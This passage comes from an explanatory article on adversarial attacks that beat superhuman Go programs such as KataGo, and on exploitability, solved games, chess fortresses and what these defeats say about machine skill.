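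The researchers then trained the May 2023 adversary for another 293 processor-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train the new KataGo. The adversary learned to build large, oblong rings and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

These results count against the idea that KataGo merely needs more training on rings. Wang and colleagues had guessed from their training curves that an adversary might need about 10,000 processor-days to win 90% of games against the May 2023 network. A year later, a run that used far less computation came fairly close to a 90% win rate against a network with nearly five times as much special training. KataGo learns to handle the rings it trains on, but that skill doesn't extend reliably to a ring of another size or in another place. A person who can defend against one ring can defend against all of them, by capturing the small group inside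 before the ring runs out of liberties.

People can also carry out the newer attacks. Pelrine, the researchers' Go expert, studied the game records and used a large ring to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The plan with the fixed inner shape was much harder, and he needed more than 20 attempts to win with it at 512 visits.

### The gift attack

One adversary won without using rings, by getting KataGo to give away two stones. Hoping for more variety, Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version that had not yet learned to use rings, and they trained it against the December 2023 network. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, a setting well above the threshold for superhuman play.

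The trick depends on superko, the rule against recreating an earlier board position. Go players know the pattern as "sending two, returning one":

1. KataGo has a single stone that its opponent could capture. It plays a second stone next to it.
2. The adversary captures both stones by playing one of its own.
3. KataGo needs to capture that stone back. But this would leave the board exactly as it was before step 1, so the rule forbids it.

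By then the adversary has brought a dead group back to life, which decides the game. KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even under rules that allow the recapture. KataGo also trained with superko, and its input marks the moves that superko forbids.

Wu attributes this to the network generalising too far from ordinary games. Superko matters in only a tiny fraction of positions, and the network has apparently learned that it never matters. The same shape, or one like it, comes up reasonably often in normal play, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. Wu found that the network's raw output in the attack positions stayed the same when he switched to a different version of the superko rule, even though one version also depends on whose turn it is and would permit the recapture in step 3.

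This blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search can correct it. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits, and Pelrine could reproduce the attack only when KataGo hardly searched. After Wu added positions from these games to the training, the adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The gift attack was much easier to fix than the cyclic attack, and it doesn't involve rings or liberties. But in both cases, a shortcut that works in nearly every ordinary game fails in a rare situation that an opponent can create on purpose.

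### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's training positions depended on what he and other players happened to find. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process. They started with the 2022 network and its original adversary, trained the network until it could beat the adversary, then trained the adversary until it could beat the improved network, and so on for nine rounds. During the defence phases, 18% of the network's games were against the latest adversary, a far larger share than in KataGo's own training, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general strength.

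In each defence phase, the network soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary's general play was terrible. The nine defence phases took 282 processor-days in total, while the attack phases took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

The ninth adversary, which the network never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries varied the ring's size, its position and the shape of the stones inside it. One made a very large inner group, and the last usually made a small diamond. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to a human player and don't make the attack harder to stop.

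The final network didn't forget how to beat the early adversaries as it trained against later ones. With at least 16 visits, it beat all the adversaries it had trained against, probably because its training data still included games from every round. Even so, the network had no general method for rings.

The researchers also trained two new adversaries against the final network without using any of the intermediate versions. Both rediscovered cyclic attacks, and at 512 visits they won 81% and 91% of their games. Training one of them took less than 5% of the computation used to train the network. This adversary set out many stones that the network could have captured at once, then threatened to split the ring. The network responded by connecting its own stones, although capturing almost any of the loose ones would have saved it. But at 4,096 visits, the two adversaries won only 4% and 5% of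 their games. The nine rounds had therefore made the network harder to attack when it searched a lot, but about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary play.

### A network without convolutions

Cyclic attacks have also beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. As far as anyone knows, all of them use convolutional networks, which is consistent with convolution being the cause. When Wu proposed his hypothesis, he said he had no idea whether another design would do better, since nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

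Tseng and colleagues tried one. They built a Go program around a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch within a single layer. Nothing forces it to pass messages from stone to stone. They trained it from scratch by self-play, using only its own games. At 65,536 visits a move it reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. (It lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger. Its training had not included Wu's special positions, and the old weakness had come back.)

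The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Pelrine also beat the transformer at about that many visits, and Tseng and colleagues rate this attack the easiest to carry out of his new cyclic attacks.

The network had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might do better. But the adversary also won on 13-by-13 boards, where rings are smaller and information has less far to travel. The researchers also constructed a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to cut the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, so the misjudgement depends on the ring, as it does in KataGo's network. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the position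 correctly even with the ring complete.

The table shows how well the strongest adversaries did against each defence. The last column gives the total computation used to produce each adversary, including its earlier versions.

| Defence | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
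| Attack positions, to December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because training it took little computation, and most of the adversary's computation had gone into beating KataGo. The last stage of the attack took 409 processor-days, while training the transformer took 563.

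None of these programs is human-robust, since an amateur could have avoided their losses. They also have little inference-compute robustness, because each needs more search to catch up with the strongest adversaries than with a copy of itself. Training on attacks did improve training-compute robustness somewhat. At least at high settings, the four networks in the table that trained on attacks took more training compute to beat than the 2022 network.

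### How much of Wu's explanation survives

The transformer result rules out convolution as the only cause. It doesn't show that Wu is wrong about KataGo, because two designs can make the same mistake for different reasons. A transformer could also learn to add up liberties in a way that fails on rings, even though its design doesn't favour that method. Design may still matter a little, since a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained in the same way became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did.

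*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, and tests it against the cyclic adversary. The hybrid plays better in general, winning 60.9% of games on the full board, compared with 53.6% without the transformer blocks. According to the published abstract, it also "tackles" circular patterns and ladders. Tseng and colleagues describe the same result more cautiously, reporting that on a set of ring positions the hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

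The scarce-data part of the explanation has held up better, in modified form. After the new attacks came out, Wu pointed out that fights involving rings vary enormously. The ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small one or none. The stones inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and every group involved has its own number of liberties. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play produces so many of them that the network learns to handle most. Too little of that learning carries over to rings, and a few thousand examples of one kind of ring don't teach the network to handle most other kinds. Wu thinks an adversary finds one or two of the remaining gaps more or less by chance and then stops searching.

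Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only a copy of itself gains little from exploring rings, and neither side exploits the other's mistakes in judging them. This is largely Wu's point about scarcity, since self-play is why the rings are missing from the data. But it suggests a different remedy, which is to train against a varied population of opponents. Such training has produced a strong *StarCraft* program, but it takes more computation. Strong programs for poker and *Stratego* came from other methods, which aim for play that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues did not test any of these methods in Go. They suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, because the attacks took up nearly all the computation in their nine rounds. They also propose letting a program keep learning while in use, so that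 an opponent can't practise against a fixed target.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's developers began to move away from purely convolutional networks in mid-2026, when they released a design based on transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* announced that the analysis service had switched to the strongest of the new networks. It reported much stronger analysis at the same number of visits and about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but it did not mention rings.

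As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against an adversary trained to beat them. The most recent KataGo network in a published test of this kind dates from May 2024. A larger type of network was just becoming available then, but Tseng and colleagues left it out because they would have had to adapt their software.

There are reasons to expect either result. The earlier transformer lost to rings, but it was much weaker than KataGo, and its self-play included no attack positions. KataGo's developers have trained different kinds of network on the same collection of games. If they did this again, the new transformers have learned from several years of ring positions, and may also have learned more from each one. But every earlier KataGo network that beat the existing adversaries lost to a retrained adversary.

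A convincing test would take several long attempts. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a plan that worked against deep search. Of the three adversaries trained against the network from the last of the nine rounds, two had no success at 4,096 visits and the third won 59% of its games. If the researchers had trained only the first two, they might have concluded that the defence had worked.

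## How far is beating strong opponents from playing well in every position?

Each successful attack on KataGo shows only that its worst possible result is at least as bad as its result against that attack. Game theory defines the worst result exactly, and in a few simple games a solver can also check every move. By either standard, players with good match results are often far from perfect.

### Best response and exploitability

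A *best response* to a fixed player is the strategy that scores best against that player, however badly it does against anyone else. *Exploitability* is how much the fixed player loses to it, compared with the result of perfect play by both sides:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^{*} - \min_{\beta} v(\pi, \beta)$$

Here v(π, β) is the average result of player π against opponent β, the minimum is over all possible opponents, and v* is the result when both sides play perfectly. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages this over both seats. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, v* then averages to zero, so nobody needs to know which side wins with perfect play.

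A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30% breaks even against an opponent who chooses all three equally often. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, so the player loses 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.1 per game on average. No other strategy does better against this player, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. Someone who always plays rock also breaks even against the opponent who mixes equally, but has an exploitability of 1.

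That opponent is the perfect player of this game, and a match against it doesn't reveal the difference between the two. No opponent can exploit a perfect player, but it doesn't look for weaknesses in its opponents. Timbers and colleagues found the same problem in Leduc poker, a small version of poker. They trained an agent with a standard learning method and matched it against a nearly perfect program, which won only 30% of what a best response would have won. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than one that chose its moves at random.

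Exploitability has the opposite fault, because it measures only the worst case. KataGo loses 97% of its games to the cyclic adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.94 out of 1. A program that resigns on the first move scores 1. Go and chess have no hidden information or chance, so if a program always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent can repeat a winning line against it forever. Such a program also scores 1 if it has just one losing line with each colour. Nearly every imperfect program would therefore score close to 1. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit, which is the idea behind Tseng and colleagues' measure of training-compute robustness.

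### Why one rating can't describe the loop

An Elo rating fails for a different reason. Solving the Elo formula for the difference in ratings shows what lead a 97% score implies:

$$R_{\text{adversary}} - R_{\text{KataGo}} = 400 \log_{10} \frac{0.97}{0.03} \approx 604$$

Amateurs beat the adversary, even though its results against KataGo would put it at least 1,250 points above the best human player. KataGo's estimated lead over the top-ranked human is about 655 points at 512 visits, and the adversary won 97% of its games against a KataGo that searched eight times as much.

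A rating system would fit these results poorly. Suppose the adversary, KataGo and an amateur all play each other equally often, and the amateur always loses to KataGo and always beats the adversary. Over two games, one against each opponent, the adversary would average 0.97 points, KataGo 1.03 and the amateur 1.00. The system would give all three almost the same rating and predict close games, although every pairing is one-sided.

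Some researchers have stopped using Elo for this reason. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares search methods across more than 400 game environments using two ranking methods that allow for loops. But no ranking method can reveal a loop if the pool lacks the opponent that completes it, and before 2022 no such opponent had played KataGo.

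### Do loops disappear among strong players?

Loops may occur mainly in weak play. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of loops at that strength. In the middle, many styles beat some rivals and lose to others. Near the upper end, style matters less and the stronger player usually wins. The shape also narrows at the bottom, where players are trying to lose.

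There is a proof that Go contains a loop of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> players in which each beats the next, but these players are artificial. Each uses its first stones as a code to identify itself, reads the opponent's code, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a table. Nobody would play like this, so the proof is weak evidence for such loops among serious players.

The evidence for the shape itself is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players for each of several games by running two standard search methods at different depths and with different random numbers. Some of these players were designed to lose. The researchers then found the mix of players that no other player could beat on average, removed its members as the top cluster, and repeated this with the rest. A large cluster means many players with no clear order among them. The clusters were largest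 at medium strength, as the hypothesis predicts.

Games between people show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports that loops are most common between about 1300 and 1700 Elo, well below master level. *JiangJun* (2023) finds the spinning-top shape in online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

The loop through KataGo is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. In its simplest version, players form layers, and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. KataGo, the adversary and the amateur would then have to share a layer, although one is superhuman and another ranks around 17 kyu. A looser version compares whole clusters of players, so it allows individual upsets like this.

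The hypothesis could also be true if height means closeness to perfect play, because KataGo's exploitability then puts it well below the highest point. But a player could then beat every available opponent and still be in the part of the spinning top where loops are common, so the hypothesis would offer little reassurance about superhuman programs.

The experiments were very unlikely to find such a loop, because their Go players used a 3-by-3 board and none had trained to beat one particular opponent. People in online games also rarely get thousands of attempts against an opponent who never adapts. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that loops may be a bigger problem for learning programs than for people, and mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2*.

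### Measured exploitability in poker

Poker researchers have used exploitability for years, because hidden cards make match results especially misleading. But two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, too many for anyone to calculate an exact best response. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) estimated a lower bound on exploitability instead.

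Their exploiter can query how the program it is playing would act with any hand. After each bet, it uses the answers to update the probability of every hand the program might hold. It then chooses the action that would win the most, allowing for an immediate fold but otherwise assuming that nobody bets again. This plan is crude because it looks only one action ahead, but the program's exploitability is at least as large as the exploiter's average winnings.

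The tested programs included Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship. There, Slumbot lost an average of 0.012 big blinds per hand and Act1 lost 0.017 (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Against the exploiter, Slumbot lost about 4.0 big blinds per hand and Act1 about 3.3. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75, the average of the two forced bets.

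Exploitability and match results can rank players differently, so neither measure can replace the other. Folding every hand is less exploitable than the strategy of either Act1 or Slumbot, although both programs would easily beat someone who did it. Act1 was also less exploitable than Slumbot but had lost to it in the championship.

Much of the weakness arose because the programs treated similar hands as identical, to make the game small enough to solve, while the exploiter always knew exactly which cards it held. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that didn't group hands this way. With only four actions available, the exploiter lost 0.54 big blinds a hand, although a true best response with the same actions would have won 0.09. When they allowed 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, the exploiter won 2.4, revealing a weakness that the first test had missed.

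### Measured exploitability in chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-built exploiter with one that learns, using much the same method that Wang and colleagues later used against KataGo. They tested it on two small games where the exact exploitability is known. With neural networks, it found 86% to 97% of that exploitability.

They then trained the exploiter against their own copies of AlphaZero. In chess, it beat a copy that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not one that had trained for 100,000 or more. The later copies may still have had weaknesses it could exploit. It started from random play and never won a game against them, so it had nothing to learn from. The chess copy was also weak, since even with search it could not beat Stockfish above level 5.

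The Go copy was much stronger, and without any search it won every game against two older Go programs. The exploiter learned to beat it at every amount of search tested, although the exploit took longer to find with more search. The 90% and 65% win rates above come from a later version of this work.

In the 2020 experiments, the exploiter won because of the scoring rules, as in the pass attack on KataGo. In one case, the search had lowered its estimate for passing from 1.0 to 0.23 by the time the program had to move. The program still passed, because passing had already received so many visits that it remained the most visited move.

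### Nim, where arithmetic gives the right move

In a solved game, we can check a player's moves directly, without searching for an opponent who can expose its mistakes. Nim is a good example because its solution fits in a few lines. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the right move, write each heap as a sum of ones, twos, fours and so on, using each at most once. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

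| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player to move is losing if every total is even, and can win otherwise. Here the total for the twos is odd. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which makes every total even. This is the only winning move, because fixing the twos total with another heap would mean raising the 4 to 6 or the 5 to 7, and players can't add counters.

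The rule works because any move from an all-even position makes at least one total odd, and from any other position some move makes all the totals even. A player who keeps making them all even will take the last counter, since the totals are also even when the table is empty.

*Parity*, meaning whether a total is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn. A Go player who sees nine-tenths of the board can usually make a decent guess at who is ahead. But in Nim, hiding one heap can leave no useful information about who is winning, so a position that looks almost the same as a familiar one may have the opposite result.

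### Champions and experts

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style players on Nim and judged them by two standards. A *champion* gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, while an *expert* finds a correct move in every position that can arise.

One of their examples shows how much less a champion needs to know than an expert. The game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player can take the whole heap of 2, and from then on neither player has a real choice, because every move removes one heap. A player who has memorised that first move is a champion, but an expert must also be able to tell whether any remaining number of single counters is odd or even.

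KataGo is not a champion by this definition, because the adversary beats it from an empty board. In their experiments, Zhou and Riis used an easier test of champion play, an Elo rating against earlier versions of the same player. That rating measures only whether a player beats the available opponents.

The starting positions had 5, 6 or 7 heaps, containing 1, 3, 5, 7 counters and so on. Each player's rating rose during training, though on seven heaps it stopped rising after about 420 of the 500 rounds. The policy network's first choice was correct far more often than a random move on five heaps, but hardly more often on seven.

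The table shows how often the value network correctly judged who was winning. The last column, calculated from the winning rule, shows how often the answer "the player to move is winning" would have been correct.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network correct | Always answering "winning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

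A network that had learned only to answer "winning" would have matched the 90% on five heaps that Zhou and Riis read as a success. It would have beaten the 50% on seven heaps, so that score is worse than they suggest. Self-play is probably the cause, because the value network learns from the results of games, and if neither player can find the winning moves, the result is weak evidence of who should have won.

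Individual positions are stronger evidence. In the starting position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the policy network gave a 97.9% probability to the winning move, which takes the whole heap of 9. When the heap of 7 has two fewer counters, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of 9, but the network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight, which loses. After more than 4 million visits, the search had tried the winning move about nine times.

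On seven heaps, the starting position has three winning moves. Two of them got about 1% of 4 million visits each. (Zhou and Riis list the third incorrectly. It takes three counters from the heap of 9, not seven.)

### Is parity to blame?

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to separate the effects of the game from those of the network. In the first, they replaced the networks with a table with a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, twice the network's. The self-play method can therefore find many of the right moves on a board this small, and the network loses some of them because it generalises from one position to another.

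The other experiment changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The networks learned the best strategy within ten rounds. But that strategy is always to take one counter, so the new game is easier in every way, not only because it lacks parity. The result therefore shows little more than that the program works.

Zhou and Riis also used small networks that read the heaps in order, although the order makes no difference, and trained them with only 50 to 100 visits a move. They say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim. In a summary by Queen Mary University of London, Riis describes the players as "becoming competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions".

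They also looked for the same weakness in chess, using Leela Chess Zero. In a position built to imitate Nim, its policy network gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. The value network judged the winning move correctly, and the search switched to it after a few visits, so the policy network's error would not have lost Leela a game.

Leela failed more seriously in a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela did not find it in over a million visits. An older kind of search, which checks every reply, would have found it almost at once. The policy network had given the right first move a probability of 16.5%, high enough that the search probably went wrong later in the line. The position does not obviously involve parity, so it is better evidence of a general blind spot than of Zhou and Riis's explanation.

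### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested AlphaZero-style players on two other games that a computer can solve. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, they take turns choosing a square of a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. Like Nim, Chomp is an *impartial* game, in which both players always have the same moves.

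Kong and colleagues compared ordinary self-play with a version that also trained on the solver's moves. The table shows how often each version chose a move the solver rated best, in 60 full games and in positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Games with no mistake | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 79% | 33 of 56 |
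| Connect Four | Self-play and solver | 0 of 60 | 85% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 61% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Self-play and solver | 34 of 60 | 95% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 47% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Self-play and solver | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

After ordinary self-play, the Chomp players made a mistake on their first move in every game on both boards. In Connect Four, the first mistake came around the second move on average. The solver rates a quick win above a slow one, so some of these mistakes may have been harmless. Others changed the outcome with best play, since the position kept switching between won, drawn and lost in the game that Kong and colleagues traced.

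The self-play player made no mistakes in the printed games on square Chomp boards. Square boards have an easy solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. An extra row or column makes the arms unequal, and no simple rule replaces this strategy.

The 10-by-11 player that trained with the solver clearly shows the difference between a champion and an expert. It played 60 games without a mistake but erred in 6 of 35 random positions, which its own games would seldom have reached. The sample is small, but testing the player only in full games would have suggested that it played perfectly.

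Zhou and Riis mainly blame the network rather than the training, because they think the network can't represent the rule. Kong and colleagues found that the same network did much better with the solver's help than without it. At least on these Chomp boards, the network could store nearly all the right moves, but self-play didn't supply them. The network may have memorised those moves, though. A 10-by-11 board has only about 353,000 possible positions, so the result doesn't show that the network learned a rule that would work on a larger board.

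A solver can identify exactly which moves are wrong, which neither a rating nor exploitability can do. But the percentage of correct moves depends on where the test positions come from. The self-play Connect Four player chose a best move 79% of the time in its own games and 59% in random positions. Neither figure is its true accuracy, and neither measures how often a mistake would lose the game against a real opponent. No solver exists for full-sized Go or chess from the opening position.

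### Chess positions that strong engines misjudge

Chess has not been solved, but people can prove the result of certain positions. In a *fortress*, the weaker side has lost a lot of material but has blocked every way in, so it can move its pieces back and forth until the game is drawn under the rules, after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. A person sees that the position is closed, but an engine that evaluates it wrongly must search a hundred moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, to reach the draw.

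In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested AlphaZero on 53 positions of this kind. One was a famous position from the physicist Roger Penrose, in which White is far behind in material but can draw by keeping the king on white squares. A second set contained 15 hard, multi-step puzzles. AlphaZero had a shorter training run than usual and used a million search visits for each position.

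| AlphaZero's training | Puzzles solved | Fortress and Penrose positions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 12% | 4% |
| Self-play that also starts from the test positions | 76% | 96% |
| The same, with more varied moves and other aids | 94% | 100% |

AlphaZero learned to solve almost all of these positions just by playing from them, without being shown the solutions. Its network and search can therefore handle them, but the positions are missing from ordinary self-play, as large rings are in Go.

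How well training carried over to new positions depended on how similar they were to the training positions. When Zahavy and colleagues trained AlphaZero on part of the Penrose set, it solved 88% of the rest, but it solved only 12% when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another. KataGo's training on rings had much the same limit.

Researchers also tried to improve AlphaZero without showing it any of the test positions. They trained one network to play as a team of ten players, and rewarded nine of them for reaching positions that the others didn't. The team solved two of the notoriously difficult Penrose positions. On a set of 200 puzzles known to trouble engines, the team solved about 16% more than its best single player did, if a puzzle counts as solved when any member finds the answer.

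In a real game, though, the program has to choose which member of the team to use. The selection rule improved results by about 9% on those 200 puzzles and not at all on the Penrose set. In matches, the team was 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero when each opening went to the player with the best record in it. Variety helps, but on fortresses it helped far less than practice on similar positions.

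Engines have become much stronger since then. *PAWN* (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3692 and the original Stockfish at 2747, a gap at which the older version should win none of 100 games. It is less clear whether the newest engines also evaluate fortresses correctly. The latest good example is a game in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which Leela drew against Stockfish by building a fortress in a lost position. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and put its advantage at 7 pawns. Its estimate stayed above 3 for more than 100 moves, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning.

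In that game, Leela's network evaluated the position correctly and Stockfish didn't, so not all strong engines share the weakness. But we can't tell from one game how often either engine evaluates fortresses correctly, and nobody appears to have published a systematic test of Stockfish 18 on them. Its rating is no substitute for such a test, because fortresses are rare and misjudging one often loses only half a point.

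## Do these defeats show that the programs lack skill?

An amateur could have avoided all of KataGo's losses to the cyclic adversary, but would have almost no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game. Some people conclude that the programs never understood Go, and others that they have real skill with a gap in it. A third possibility is that "skill" refers to several abilities that occur together in people, and that a program can have some of them without the others.

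### What each reading predicts

Almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, and KataGo still outplays professionals there. This makes it hard to believe that KataGo never understood Go in general, because it would then play well only in positions much like those it trained on. It is easier to believe that KataGo doesn't understand surrounded rings, because it needed more training to handle an oblong one, which someone who understands why one surrounded ring dies would not need.

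A commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed a stricter version in 2023. If a network can't recognise rings at all, training might teach it to guard against rings in one corner of the board, so the adversary would move to another corner. The network would then learn about that corner and forget the first, and this cycle would repeat forever. Tseng and colleagues came close to testing this when they ran nine rounds of attack and defence. Their network lost to each new adversary but kept beating the old ones, so it did accumulate knowledge about rings, though only piece by piece.

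If the programs have real skill with a gap in it, there should be a boundary between the positions they judge well and those they don't. The edited positions are good evidence of such a boundary, because cutting a ring with a single stone often corrects the evaluation. Any Go player can also follow the attack, in which the adversary keeps a small group alive and wins a race to capture. As people in the same discussion pointed out, it might instead have won through a series of slightly odd moves with no plan that anyone could describe. KataGo's mistake is a distorted version of a true principle, that a large connected group with many liberties is nearly always safe.

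Go programs have several known gaps in their skill. They have also mishandled ladders, the Flying Dagger opening, the superko rule and the decision to pass. People found each weakness only by running into it or searching for it, so nobody knows how many remain. A player with enough gaps would be hard to distinguish from one who doesn't understand the game.

If skill is several abilities, a program could be better than anyone at judging who is ahead and worse than a beginner at noticing that a ring of stones is running out of liberties. People probably can't develop so unevenly, because long before becoming a professional, a person who overlooked such captures would lose to opponents who noticed them. KataGo's opponents in self-play had the same weakness and never exploited it. This explanation could be made to fit any defeat, because someone can always invent an ability afterward that the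 program must have lacked. To test it, researchers would have to name the abilities in advance and show that scores on them rise together in people but not in programs.

These last two readings are compatible, but they lead to different guesses about where the next weakness will be. A gap in an otherwise human-like skill would most likely be somewhere people also have difficulty. The known weaknesses are mostly in skills people learn early, such as reading ladders, counting liberties and not giving stones away. That favours the idea of separate abilities, although researchers may be more likely to notice failures that a beginner could have avoided.

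### Is any Go program superhuman?

Soon after Kellin Pelrine's wins became public, a LessWrong post argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players could beat the best ones. The post originally called Go "un-solved", but the wording changed after readers objected that nobody had ever solved it.

The author argued that people win at Go and chess by knowing something their opponent doesn't, and that the match score doesn't show where they learned it. Anyone preparing to play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use whatever it found. A win over Carlsen would count whether the idea behind it came from the computer, a friend or an opening book.

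Critics replied that finding the attack on KataGo had taken a substantial share of the computation used to train KataGo, and that the attack did not change the program's general strength. One critic changed the Carlsen example so that the challenger had a perfect simulation of Carlsen and could train a program against it over millions of games. The critic said it would then be debatable whether the challenger or the computer had beaten Carlsen. The author answered that nobody can memorise millions of games, so the computer would have to do what a coach does and reduce its findings to a plan that a person can learn and apply to new positions. The author also doubted that Carlsen had any flaw simple enough for a weak player to exploit.

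Pelrine's games support the comparison with ordinary preparation, because he played without computer help and adapted the plan to several programs. The effort needed to find the plan helps explain why the weakness went unexploited for so long, but that effort matters less once the plan is public, because the next player can learn it from game records.

Even if only the score counts, people can disagree about which score to use. KataGo would beat any professional who played normally, yet it lost to a program ranked around 17 kyu. If Pelrine's wins show that KataGo isn't superhuman, that program's wins show it equally well, and nobody would call that program a strong player. The critics are right that KataGo's results against ordinary opponents didn't change, but that settles the question only if strength means results against ordinary opponents. By that definition, which is the usual one,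 KataGo was superhuman in 2023, though it wasn't if superhuman means that no person can beat it. People still disagree about whether someone who has read about the attack is an ordinary opponent.

One commenter thought the exploit might be specific to KataGo, but withdrew the objection after hearing about the wins against other programs. David Wu added that when he tried ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method, all three misjudged them badly.

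### Losing the same way twice

People change their plans after a loss, but KataGo's parameters stay fixed between games. The adversary therefore wins 97% of games both because KataGo misses the danger and because it doesn't learn from its losses.

Counting only the first game against each new plan would separate them, and KataGo would still do badly. In the game described earlier, it had more than a hundred moves to detect that its ring was being surrounded. People who played the adversary on the KGS server also had little time to learn how it played, unless they faced it repeatedly, yet they held it to a beginner's rank.

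The fair comparison is arguably between a person and KataGo together with its developers, who change the program after defeats. Even then, KataGo learns more slowly than a person, since retrained adversaries soon beat each repaired version.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The cyclic attack is weak evidence of how far ahead of people the programs are in ordinary play. The best recent evidence is the match that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked professional, played against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He took Black with two handicap stones and won 2–1.

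Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds for every move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A fast home computer can run KataGo for tens of thousands of visits in 20 seconds, and the program surpasses the best humans at around 100, so even a much slower network would have had plenty of time.

观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, puts Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points. The last column is that figure minus his winning margin, which is roughly how much of the head start KataGo won back.

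| Game | Result | Moves | Points KataGo won back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | all of them |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | about 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | about 7 |

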